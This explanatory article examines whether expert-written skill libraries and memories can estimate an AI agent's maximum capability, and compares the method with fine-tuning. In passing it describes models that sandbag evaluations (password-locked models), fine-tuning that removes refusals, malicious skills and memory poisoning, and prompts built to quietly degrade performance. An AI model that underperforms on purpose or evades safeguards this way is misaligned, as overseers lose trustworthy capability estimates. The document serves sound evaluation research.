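# Expert-written skill libraries and memories as a worst-case test of AI agent capability

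## What is a seeded skill library, and why test an agent with one?

A seeded skill library is a collection of written procedures that evaluators prepare and give to an AI agent before they test it. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, files and commands. Many agents can now save notes and reusable procedures as they work, so an agent may become more capable after its evaluation, even if nobody changes the underlying model. Seeding is one way to anticipate this. A red team (a group of experts who look for the worst case) writes the best procedures and notes it can and loads them into the agent. The team treats the agent's score as an estimate of the most it could achieve with procedures and notes it wrote itself.

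### The cold-start problem

In the standard test, an agent starts each task cold, with an empty skill library and an empty memory, so it can't use anything it worked out in earlier tasks. This keeps results comparable, but it measures how the agent performs before it has built up a library or memory to draw on.

Testing an agent only on its first attempt can miss the benefit of memory. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gave agents 97 bank customer-service tasks and four attempts at each. Some agents had an external memory that started empty and stayed active across attempts; the others kept nothing. The two groups did equally well on the first attempt, but the agents with memory did better on later ones. Over all four attempts, the model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often with memory as without it when told only whether each attempt was right or wrong. When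 it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it never solved without memory.

These figures call for some caution because the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The agents were also repeating the same 97 tasks, so part of the gain comes from recalling those tasks rather than from a broader ability. Still, the model's measured performance improved without any change to its weights.

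A similar argument applies to an agent's behavior. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) treats the safety of an agent with memory as something that changes as its memory accumulates, even when nobody has tampered with that memory. Existing benchmarks cover parts of this, but the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found no family of benchmarks that requires an agent to manage its stored material, act on it and recover from bad entries within a single test.

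### Agents, harnesses and memory

A language model's weights are numbers set during training, and they normally stay fixed when the model is used. The model works on the text in its context window, which limits how much it can take in at once. The software around the model, called the harness, controls much of what goes into that window. It supplies tools, runs commands, returns the results and loads stored material.

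Without such storage, an agent starts from nothing each time. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and still approaches the next one as if it were new. Skills and persistent memory can both help. A skill is a reusable written procedure for a class of tasks, often with scripts and reference files, and a skill library is the set of skills an agent can load during a task. Persistent memory consists of notes, lessons or records that carry over from one task to the next. Jiang and colleagues liken the difference to psychologists' distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true, although a note such as "when the transfer fails, check the account type first" is a bit of both.

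Researchers also use "memory" for information stored inside a model, for instance by editing its weights. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates this from external memory, kept in text or databases, which people can usually read and correct but which depends heavily on what gets written down and whether the system finds it again. Seeding involves only external memory. Changing the weights is fine-tuning, a different way of drawing out what a model can do.

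More memory does not always make an agent more capable. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an experiment in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept 10 and got much further. The newer model may well have got further anyway, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of good notes. Lorica suggests a better control, which is to run the agent alongside an identical copy whose memory is wiped between tasks. *DelegateEval* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents that perform services for people, similarly calls for comparing an agent's performance on independent tasks before and after an update.

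### What a skill file contains and how an agent loads it

The most widely documented format is Agent Skills, which the AI company Anthropic introduced. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder with at least one file, named SKILL.md. The file opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, and then gives instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. An invented example might look like this:

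```
---
name: spreadsheet-audit
description: Finds broken formulas and wrong totals.
  Use when a task involves checking a workbook.
---
1. Run scripts/list_formulas.py on the workbook.
2. Recompute each total and compare it with the stored value.
3. If the sheet has merged cells, read
   references/merged-cells.md before changing anything.
```

Skills load in stages, as Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent* explains. When a session starts, the harness scans certain folders for SKILL.md files and shows the model only their names and descriptions. Each entry takes up about 50 to 100 tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the model matches a skill to the task, it opens the full file, which should be under 5,000 tokens. It reads the supporting files only when the instructions point to them.

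Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) illustrates this with a skill for PDF documents. The model reads a separate file on forms only if it has a form to fill in. It can also run a bundled script that extracts the form's fields without loading the script or the document into its context window. A library can therefore be far larger than the context window.

Because skills load in stages, an excellent skill does nothing if the agent never opens it, so much depends on the one-line description and on the harness. Lorica cites an agent framework that had stored the right rule for every recurring puzzle but automatically picked only six memory entries per task, so the rule turned up on just 40 of the 154 occasions when it could have helped. But *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs agents with and without skills, found that agents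 usually discovered the relevant skills, and that many of the remaining failures came after they had opened them.

### From Voyager to the libraries of 2026

The idea of a skill library for language-model agents goes back at least to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an agent of the same name that played the video game Minecraft. Voyager used OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights the researchers could not change. It wrote small programs, ran them, and revised them using the game's feedback and any error messages. When a second copy of GPT-4 judged that a program had completed its task, Voyager stored the program with a description. For a new task, it retrieved the five most relevant programs and could build more complex ones from them.

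Wang and colleagues then put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and four tasks it had not seen. With its library, Voyager completed every task in all three runs, in about 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without the library, it took about 26 to 36 rounds and failed one run. A simpler agent, AutoGPT, solved none of the four tasks by itself, but solved three of them at least once when given Voyager's library.

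That last result matters most for seeding because it shows that an agent can benefit from a library it did not write. The evidence is thin, with three runs per task in a single game, and AutoGPT succeeded inconsistently. Both agents relied on GPT-4, so the test provides little evidence about whether a library carries over between models. Tablan and colleagues have since tested that directly and found that Mistral Large and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each did better with the memory the other had built than with none.

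Voyager's skills were programs for one game. Anthropic launched Agent Skills on 16 October 2025 as a format for any kind of work, and made it an open standard on 18 December. In the launch text, Anthropic compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee, which suggests a human author. It also says it hopes agents will one day create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

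Some of that already exists. Nous Research's agent Hermes has one folder for its built-in skills, those its user has installed and those it has written, and it can modify or delete any of them, according to Nous Research's *Skills System*. *Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft service that derives skills from the records agents leave when they run. Ready-made skills are also available in community collections, where Li and colleagues counted about two million when they assembled their benchmark. An agent that passes a cold-start test can thus acquire new procedures from its own work or from strangers, and a test of what it could learn alone has to separate those two sources.

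### Why safety testing looks for the maximum

Evaluators concerned about dangerous abilities already try to draw out the best performance a model can reach, which is usually called capability elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists common techniques, including better prompts, access to tools, and generating several answers and choosing the best. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would. AISI has also found that agents' measured capability changes when evaluators raise the limit on computing power during a test. Seeding a library applies the same approach to stored material.

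The effort matters because the results are used to support inability arguments, which hold that a system cannot cause a particular harm because it lacks the capability. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) define inability as lacking the capability even without any safeguards. They note that developers largely rely on such arguments, openly or implicitly, for current systems. In their template for cyberattacks, part of the evidence might be that a model scores no higher than a human apprentice at finding vulnerabilities.

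An inability argument must rest on the highest score any copy of the agent could plausibly reach, not on the average. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an agent becomes dangerous at a score of 40%. It scores 15% from a cold start and averages 25% after six months of use, but one copy with unusually good notes reaches 45%. The inability argument is then false, even though the average is well below 40%.

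*Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to arguments of this type, says developers must show that a system will remain incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment. The guide suggests monitoring the system after release, forecasting its capabilities, and leaving a wide margin of safety. In a seeded test, evaluators instead try to write the agent's future notes in advance and see what the agent can do with them.

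### What goes into the seeded state

The seeded state is everything the evaluators put in place before the test begins. It has three ingredients.

Hand-written skills are the most familiar kind. An expert explains how to do a class of tasks, ideally without revealing the answers to the test tasks. Li and colleagues enforce this rule in SkillsBench because an agent given the solution could copy it instead of working it out.

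Seeded lessons are shorter and tell the agent what to do or avoid, much like lessons it might have learned from experience. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) simulated an expert who marked ten of an agent's early tasks as right or wrong. They used that graded experience to fill the agent's playbook before deployment and left the ten tasks out of the scoring. The seeded agent did better than the same agent without seeding. The expert supplied only the grades and the system derived the lessons, but a red team could write the lessons itself.

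Curated notes record facts about the working environment, such as where a configuration file is or which command fails without warning. Lorica recommends keeping verified fixes and hard-won lessons over old conversations, which is sensible advice for a red team too.

In a seeded test, "adversarial" means that the evaluator tries to make the agent as capable as possible. This differs from planting malicious text to hijack an agent, where the attacker wants it to do something its user does not want. Such attacks are a growing problem. *SkillTester* (2026) cites an audit by the security firm Snyk that confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 public skills, and Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major marketplace and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. *MemSecBench* (2026) tests attacks in which harmful content enters an agent's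 memory through its normal interface during an ordinary task.

### The central question

The quantity to estimate is the best score the agent could get from any reachable state, meaning any library and memory it could build by itself within a stated budget of time, feedback and access. The question is whether the seeded score exceeds that best score, and by how much. The budget is part of the definition because the best score depends on it. In the banking experiment, the same model improved by very different amounts depending on whether it received only a verdict or a full correction.

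If the agent could work its way up to 45%, a seeded score of 60% overestimates its best reachable score by 15 points, and one of 35% underestimates it by 10. An overestimate may lead a developer to restrict a system that was safe, while an underestimate may lead one to release a system that later becomes dangerous. The method therefore relies on the assumption that the seeded state performs at least as well as any reachable state, which can be called the dominance assumption.

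Some evidence suggests that experts write better skills than agents do. On SkillsBench, expert-written skills raised pass rates, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them. Chen (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, traces much of the value of an expert's skill to knowledge that the model does not write down on its own. This knowledge makes the seeded agent stronger, but if the agent could never have produced it, the seeded score may be higher than any the agent could have reached by itself. Chen's models had no practice tasks or feedback, so the finding does not show how much of the missing knowledge an agent would learn from experience.

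As of December 2026, no published dangerous-capability evaluation appears to make the full comparison, which would test an agent on the same tasks from a cold start, with the best library and memory a red team can write, and with the agent's own accumulated material. The nearest is probably *When Skills Don't Help* (2026), which re-analyses 180 runs of an agent on capture-the-flag exercises, where the contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. The agent had worked with four sets of documentation, from 591 to 36,001 tokens long, which the paper labels as no skills, skills drawn from experience, curated skills and comprehensive skills. The extra documentation made little difference. The paper attributes this to tools that returned such fast and precise feedback that the agent could correct itself without a written procedure. However, sorting existing documents into categories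 after the fact is a much weaker test than asking a red team to write the strongest library it can.

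## How closely does a written library resemble fine-tuning?

Evaluators already use fine-tuning to look for the most a model can do, and it is better tested than seeding a library. They train the model a little further on good examples of a task, or reward it for succeeding, and then test it. Seeding a library has the same purpose but uses text instead of training. If the two methods are alike, what researchers have learned about fine-tuning, including how it fails, should apply to seeding too.

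### Password-locked models

Fine-tuning is useful here because a model may have an ability it doesn't show. A poor prompt can hide the ability, or the model might underperform on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Real cases are hard to study because nobody knows how much ability is hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by building models with a hidden ability of known size.

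For each task, the researchers collected good answers and answers from a much weaker model, then trained a strong model on both. The strong model learned to give the good answer when a question came with a password and to imitate the weak model otherwise. In the coding version, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote code like that of a model with 1 billion unless it saw the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model without using the password. They used the model's score with the password to measure how much ability there was to recover.

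On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. But multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize.

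Training on one branch of mathematics also recovered performance on the others, and training on one locked task could recover another, even when each had its own password. But training on examples from a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to recover the locked subjects.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often well short of its own hidden ability, however many examples it saw. The researchers also tried rewarding correct answers without using demonstrations. This recovered most of the ability in coding, but it worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak model, because it produced too few correct answers to reward.

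Greenblatt and colleagues therefore warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when good demonstrations are unavailable, for instance because the model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating. The same worry applies to seeding, because if red team members are worse at a task than the model could be, the skills they write will describe a worse way of doing it.

The hidden ability may have been unusually easy to bring back with a handful of examples because the researchers had trained it into the model themselves. In a small test, models that had learned the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned it later. The study also did not test unlocking with text, and nobody appears to have given a locked model a written library and measured how much of the ability returned. Greenblatt and colleagues say their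 models would suit such tests badly, since they made no special effort to make the locks withstand clever prompts.

### What a prompt may supply

Greenblatt and colleagues say a model possesses a capability if it does the task well with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not in effect supply the capability. For example, if the task is to translate single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French-English dictionary, because the model would then only have to look up each word.

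A skill library is often more like the dictionary. An expert's procedure for auditing a spreadsheet, for example, contains knowledge that the model may not have had, so under this rule a high seeded score might be weak evidence of the model's own capability.

But the rule can't simply carry over to agents with memory. An agent that translated documents for a year, with users correcting its mistakes, could compile the dictionary itself. The model still wouldn't possess French in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, but the agent would translate well, and an estimate of what it could achieve by accumulating notes should include that. So in a seeded test, whether a note counts as permissible help or as an answer depends on what the agent could have worked out alone.

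### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to help decide whether to release gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Testing the models only as released would not show what they might do after an attacker modified them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that standard tests of an open-weight model's answers give only a lower bound on the worst case, and it calls adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release.

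In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as the attacker, using the larger of the two models. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialized data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero, and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

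For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web and gave it specialized questions, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. This training helped considerably. On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. The researchers also compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three.

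The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, gave it a terminal and a browser, and blocked websites that carried the solutions. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The researchers then had the model imitate a stronger model's successful solutions, make repeated attempts, and choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. On five simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without hints.

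According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even this fine-tuning did not bring the model to the High threshold. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, examined the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. The review was narrow because each recommendation had to be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not disclose them, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to them.

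These capability levels are now out of date. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the AI Security Institute (AISI). In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two models had beaten its hardest range in every completed run, without human help and by routes its designers had not planned. The models' cyber safeguards were off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI's ranges differ from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but 0% without hints no longer reflects what AI can do. Open-weight models aren't far behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the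 best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The cybersecurity training in the gpt-oss study did little because most failures had nothing to do with hacking. The model misjudged the time limits on its tools, wasted time on slow commands and dropped promising approaches too soon. Seeding the agent with written lessons could plausibly help with such habits. A note might say which commands hang, or tell the agent to finish testing an idea before moving on. But Wallace and colleagues also saw the model underuse the hints they gave it, so it might not have used the notes either. They did not test a skill library or memory, though they say that more elaborate software that helps an agent keep track of its state and delegate work might have raised the scores.

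### The case for the analogy

The best evidence that text can substitute for training comes from software that automatically writes and revises a model's instructions. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared a program of the same name with reinforcement learning on six tasks. GEPA runs the model on a few training examples and keeps a full record, including error messages. A language model uses the record to diagnose failures and propose new instructions. If these do better on the same examples, GEPA adds them to its pool of candidates. It then picks another candidate to revise, favoring those with the best score on at least some validation examples, so that it doesn't keep refining one promising prompt and miss better ones.

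With Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2% to 54.9%, while reinforcement learning reached 48.9%. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA achieved this average advantage of about six percentage points with up to 35 times fewer attempts. They attribute it to text carrying more information. Reinforcement learning reduces an attempt to a number, while GEPA can use the error message that explains why the number was zero.

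The result is impressive, but it mostly concerns speed. Each reinforcement learning run stopped after 24,000 attempts, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that recent work often uses many more, up to hundreds of thousands. The trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one on one task, which suggests that this training was far from the best that weight changes could achieve. Reinforcement learning still scored higher on AIME, a set of hard competition mathematics problems, by 38% to 32%.

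GEPA produces a set of instructions, but an agent that learns on the job needs something that can keep growing. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this with ACE, a method that maintains a playbook of short entries. Each entry holds a strategy, a fact or a common mistake, along with a count of how often it has helped or harmed. One copy of a language model, the Generator, attempts tasks and marks which entries were useful. A second copy, the Reflector, draws lessons from the attempts. A third, the Curator, turns those lessons into new entries, which ordinary software merges into the playbook.

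Adding entries one by one avoids a problem that Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. When they let a model rewrite all its notes at every step, the notes grew to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy reached 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when it could see the correct answers during practice. Without them, it reached 57.2% by learning from signals such as whether its code ran. The same model filled all three roles, so the gain did not come from a stronger model writing the notes. Feedback still mattered, since ACE's notes lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% on a task of labeling items in financial documents when the model built them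 during the test and nothing told it whether its answers were right.

ACE shows that an agent can accumulate useful text in a playbook. A red team can start from the same kind of playbook, as Asgari and colleagues did when they seeded theirs with expert-graded experience. Zhang and colleagues compared ACE only with methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, so their results don't show that the text matches fine-tuning.

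Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, set out the correspondence between the two kinds of learning most fully. Simplified, it looks like this:

| Training by gradient | Learning through text |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Playbook, memory and tools |
| An output for a training example | An attempt at a task |
| A measure of the error | Success, failure or a score |
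| The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight | A written diagnosis of what went wrong |
| An adjustment to the weights | An edit to the notes |
| Practice on stored examples | Another try at tasks that went badly |

The analogy between revising a written library and fine-tuning has been described as "functional, not formal". Fine-tuning updates a model using a calculated gradient, whereas an agent revises its library using its own diagnosis of a failure, which can be wrong, vague or contradictory. Still, the two processes go wrong in similar ways. If an agent rewrites its playbook in response to single odd failures, the playbook may swing back and forth without improving, and a fix for a new case can erase a strategy that used to work. Machine-learning researchers call these problems noisy updates and forgetting, and some of their remedies, such as learning from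 several examples at once, also apply to text.

All of this describes an agent that builds up its own notes. A seeded test tries to anticipate the results of that process. A red team that writes a library from its own expertise skips the process, so its work resembles fine-tuning only if it also tests the skills on practice tasks, studies the failures and revises the skills.

### A function that no prompt can produce

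The main theoretical objection is that changing a model's weights can make it compute things that no prompt can. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proved this for a very simple model.

Language models are built from transformer layers. In each layer, a step called attention combines information from other tokens into each token, and then a small network processes each token separately. Fine-tuning can change both parts. A prompt changes neither and only adds tokens for attention to use. The proof covers soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that need not correspond to any words. Every written prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, so written prompts cannot do anything that soft prompts cannot.

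Take two inputs that end in the same token, x₀. One is x₁ followed by x₀, and the other is x₂ followed by x₀. The model should produce y₁ at the end of the first and y₂ at the end of the second. With a prompt in front, x₀ gathers a blend of information from the input and from the prompt:

```
first input:   λ₁A₁ + μ₁p
second input:  λ₂A₂ + μ₂p
```

Here A₁ and A₂ are what x₀ would gather from each input alone, p is what it would gather from the prompt alone, and the λs and μs are positive numbers. The vector p is the same in both lines because it depends only on x₀ and the prompt. A different prompt can change p, but the new p also pushes both inputs in the same direction.

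The layer adds x₀ to this blend and hands the result to the small network. To produce y₁, the result has to equal some vector a that the network turns into y₁. To produce y₂, it has to equal some vector b that the network turns into y₂. Rearranging gives two conditions on p:

```
μ₁p = (a − x₀) − λ₁A₁
μ₂p = (b − x₀) − λ₂A₂
```

If the vectors have enough dimensions, we can choose x₁ and x₂ so that A₁ is perpendicular to A₂, a − x₀ and b − x₀. The top line then requires p to have a component opposite to A₁, but the bottom line requires p to have no component along A₁. No vector meets both requirements, so no prompt of any length works.

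Fine-tuning avoids the problem because the two inputs reach the small network as different vectors, and training can change the network to map one to y₁ and the other to y₂. Wang and colleagues tested this on a small model with ten-dimensional vectors. Adding prompt tokens reduced the error only up to a certain prompt length, while fine-tuning brought it almost to zero.

The proof rests on strong assumptions. The model has a single layer and omits a normalization step that real transformers include. Its attention matrices must have full rank, so they don't collapse different vectors into one, and its small network must turn only a limited set of vectors into each required output. The prompt must also produce the outputs exactly. Wang and colleagues leave extending this construction to deeper models as an open problem. Their separate result for models with many layers requires each layer to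 have a limited effect on its input and restricts the size of the prompt.

However, they also prove that one can construct a transformer that approximates any function in a very broad class when given the right prompt. The network's weights store approximations of all the functions, and the prompt serves as an index number that selects one. What a prompt can achieve therefore depends on what training has already put into the model.

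Experiments point the same way, though there is some disagreement over the reasons. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) studied a model that had learned to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. No prompt could adapt it perfectly to coins that each have one of two particular biases, because seeing more flips narrows its prediction toward a single bias and it was never trained to keep exactly two possibilities open. Soft prompts helped but did not remove the limit, and changing the weights was more flexible. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) examined a related technique that also places trained vectors ahead of the input. It found that these vectors can change which parts of the input a model attends to, contrary to a common view, and that the effect increases as the sequence of vectors gets longer. The technique still performed poorly.

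None of this settles what an agent can do with a library, because the theorem concerns one pass through one layer. An agent makes thousands of passes, writes down intermediate results and runs programs. If a skill comes with a script that computes the required function, the model only has to run it. The theorem gives us good reason to doubt that text and weights are interchangeable, but we can't reliably use it to predict how large the difference will be in practice.

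### Differences that matter in a test

Capacity is the most obvious difference. Weights can absorb patterns from millions of examples, while text has to fit in the context window, at least one piece at a time. In the single-layer setting, Wang and colleagues show that memorizing some sets of examples takes at least one prompt token per example. But a short text can help a lot when the model is missing a fact or a procedure. Agrawal and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code for a recently introduced AMD chip. With up to ten rounds of feedback, its code used about 4% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. With one prompt from GEPA, the figure was about 27%. GEPA had developed the prompt on the same tasks, with help from technical manuals, so the result doesn't test broader skill, but it does show that text can supply knowledge the model did not apply unaided.

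Fine-tuning also has no retrieval problem. A change to the weights affects everything the model does, whereas a stored lesson has to reach the context window first, and in Lorica's example it usually didn't. ACE avoids this by loading the whole playbook every time, which works only while the playbook fits in the context window. The provider can reduce the cost by reusing its earlier processing of the unchanged text. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, this reuse cut the cost of input by 82.6%.

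A written library is easier to inspect than fine-tuned weights. An evaluator can search it for leaked answers, delete an entry and rerun the test, which is close to impossible with altered weights. But an evaluator who can read an entry may still be unable to predict its effect. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find instructions that would lower a model's performance without misstating the task. The resulting prompt mixed the usual instructions with trivia about honey, dolphins and the Nile. With it, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied out a placeholder where its answer should have gone. A red team could weaken its own library with less conspicuous text and not notice when reading it.

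Text is also easy to reuse across models. Instructions that GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from a different company, by nine points, while instructions developed for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it by about twelve. A weight update fits only the model it was made for. Evaluators can therefore try an old library on each new model, although the smaller gain from reused instructions is a reason to revise it first.

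Fine-tuning has a decisive advantage in removing refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people can fine-tune an open-weight model to undo its safety training, and Wallace and colleagues did so without harming the model's general abilities. Text sometimes works too, and people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. But a library of honest, expert procedures isn't a jailbreak, and a model may refuse to use even an excellent skill. A seeded test would then record a low score for reasons other than inability. METR asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability, and a seeded test needs the same breakdown. It would be better still to start with a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as AISI did when it switched off the cyber safeguards.

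### Why neither method bounds the other

Writing a skill library resembles fine-tuning as a process, but the two methods don't produce the same result. Both turn experience or expertise into better performance, depend on good demonstrations or feedback, and can overfit to their examples. With either method, a failure to find improvement may only mean that the evaluators didn't look hard enough.

If fine-tuning raises an agent's score on some dangerous task from 20% to 35%, the original agent might still score above 35% with notes. Even if training is the more powerful tool, notes can contain things the training never covered, such as the layout of a particular network or a working script. Wallace and colleagues' models scored above zero on the cyber ranges only because they had hints, and specialized training did not make up for the lack of them. Some of those hints may have come close to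 giving away the answer, but an agent that had spent weeks on the same network might have written similar ones for itself. Greenblatt and colleagues say that fine-tuning does not help to estimate the gains from tools or from the software around a model.

Suppose a seeded library takes the agent to 35%. Fine-tuning might still take it further by removing refusals or bringing out an ability that text fails to reach. The password-locked models offer a small example. For the multiple-choice task, Greenblatt and colleagues put a correctly answered question in every prompt and trained the locked model to answer badly anyway. The model stayed locked despite the example in its prompt, but training on a few hundred examples unlocked it. Comparing one example with a few hundred is uneven, but it shows how a model can disregard information in its prompt that it would learn from in training.

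Combining the two methods wouldn't give a neat bound on capability either. A fine-tuned agent with a seeded library may well outperform an agent with only one of the two. But its score would still depend on how well the evaluators trained the model and wrote the library. If nobody is going to change the deployed agent's weights, the score would also include gains that the deployed agent could never make by taking notes.

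A fine-tuned score is more useful as a check on the red team. On tasks where refusals play no part, if a model does much better after training on a few good demonstrations than with the library, it probably had an ability that the library didn't bring out. The red team should rewrite the skills and run the test again before anyone treats the seeded score as a maximum.

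## How does a red team build and test a seeded state?

Nobody appears to have published a standard procedure for a seeded test, but most of the steps already exist in research on elicitation, skills and memory. An invented example shows how they fit together. A bicycle parts wholesaler wants an agent to maintain its stock database, which has grown for 20 years with little documentation. The agent will correct stock counts, repair broken reports and merge duplicate records. A red team wants to estimate how good the agent could become after months in the job.

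### Setting up the agent and its learning budget

The red team first fixes the model version, the harness and the setting in which the agent will work. For the database agent, this covers which tables it can read, whether it can run code, how many steps it gets per task, and how the harness chooses which stored material to load. If any of these changes partway through, nobody can tell how much of the score came from the library. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, designed a test for registries deciding which skills to list. They point out that a result holds only for the agent as its provider served it during the test.

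Next, the red team states how long the simulated agent could learn, what feedback it would get and what it could access. "Six months" is too vague. A usable specification might be 2,000 tasks, with error messages from the database, a manager's correction on one task in 50, and permission to read the code of old reports but not to question staff.

The feedback needs the most thought because it determines which lessons the agent can learn. A query that fails to run produces an error message, but one that runs and returns the wrong stock count may produce no warning. An agent that sees only error messages could keep reporting wrong counts indefinitely, even after it learns to write queries that run.

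### Learning alone or with a human helper

The library a red team needs depends on whether the team wants to know what the agent could learn by itself or what it could do with notes written by a knowledgeable person.

Suppose that stock counts from before 2014 include returned goods. The agent could discover this by comparing old counts with delivery records, so a note about it belongs in both libraries. Suppose also that a clerk once entered a supplier's codes backwards for a month, and only a retired administrator remembers. The agent could not discover this mistake from any record, so a note about it belongs only in the library that simulates human help.

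When estimating what the agent could learn alone, the red team can note for each entry which tasks would have exposed the fact and what feedback would have confirmed it. Someone else should check these notes, because experts easily forget how hard it was to learn what they know. The red team can also leave gaps for the agent to fill, like those in the deliberately incomplete skills of the SkillEvolBench benchmark.

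A library that simulates human help is limited instead by the helper's knowledge and resources. AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent malicious actors with different levels of technical ability, expertise in the field and computing resources. For a dangerous capability, a developer may need to estimate what the agent can do both by itself and with human help, since an agent that stays below a threshold by itself might cross it with an expert's notes.

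### How much effort is enough?

The red team also has to choose its authors. For the bicycle database, it needs someone who knows databases well and someone who has read many records of agents at work and knows how they fail. Deciding how long they should work is harder.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says evaluators should look for the performance that someone could probably reach with about as much prompting, fine-tuning and extra computing as a motivated bad actor would use. The paper's reasons include that someone may remove the safeguards, that the model may deliberately underperform, and that someone may discover a better technique after release. In one case, techniques including tools and step-by-step reasoning improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

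However, evaluators can always find another way to improve a model's performance, so the paper sees "no clear boundary" at which to stop. They could put in more quality-adjusted effort than an attacker would, but the paper considers this likely too conservative and a poor use of effort. It leaves open how much effort is right.

This is difficult partly because nobody knows in advance what an attacker will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that its elicitation resources should match those of the actors it is worried about. The assessment scored this part of the policy 75%, but noted that the developer could have stated what resources it assumed and how much compute it would use for fine-tuning. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge whether the developer did enough elicitation.

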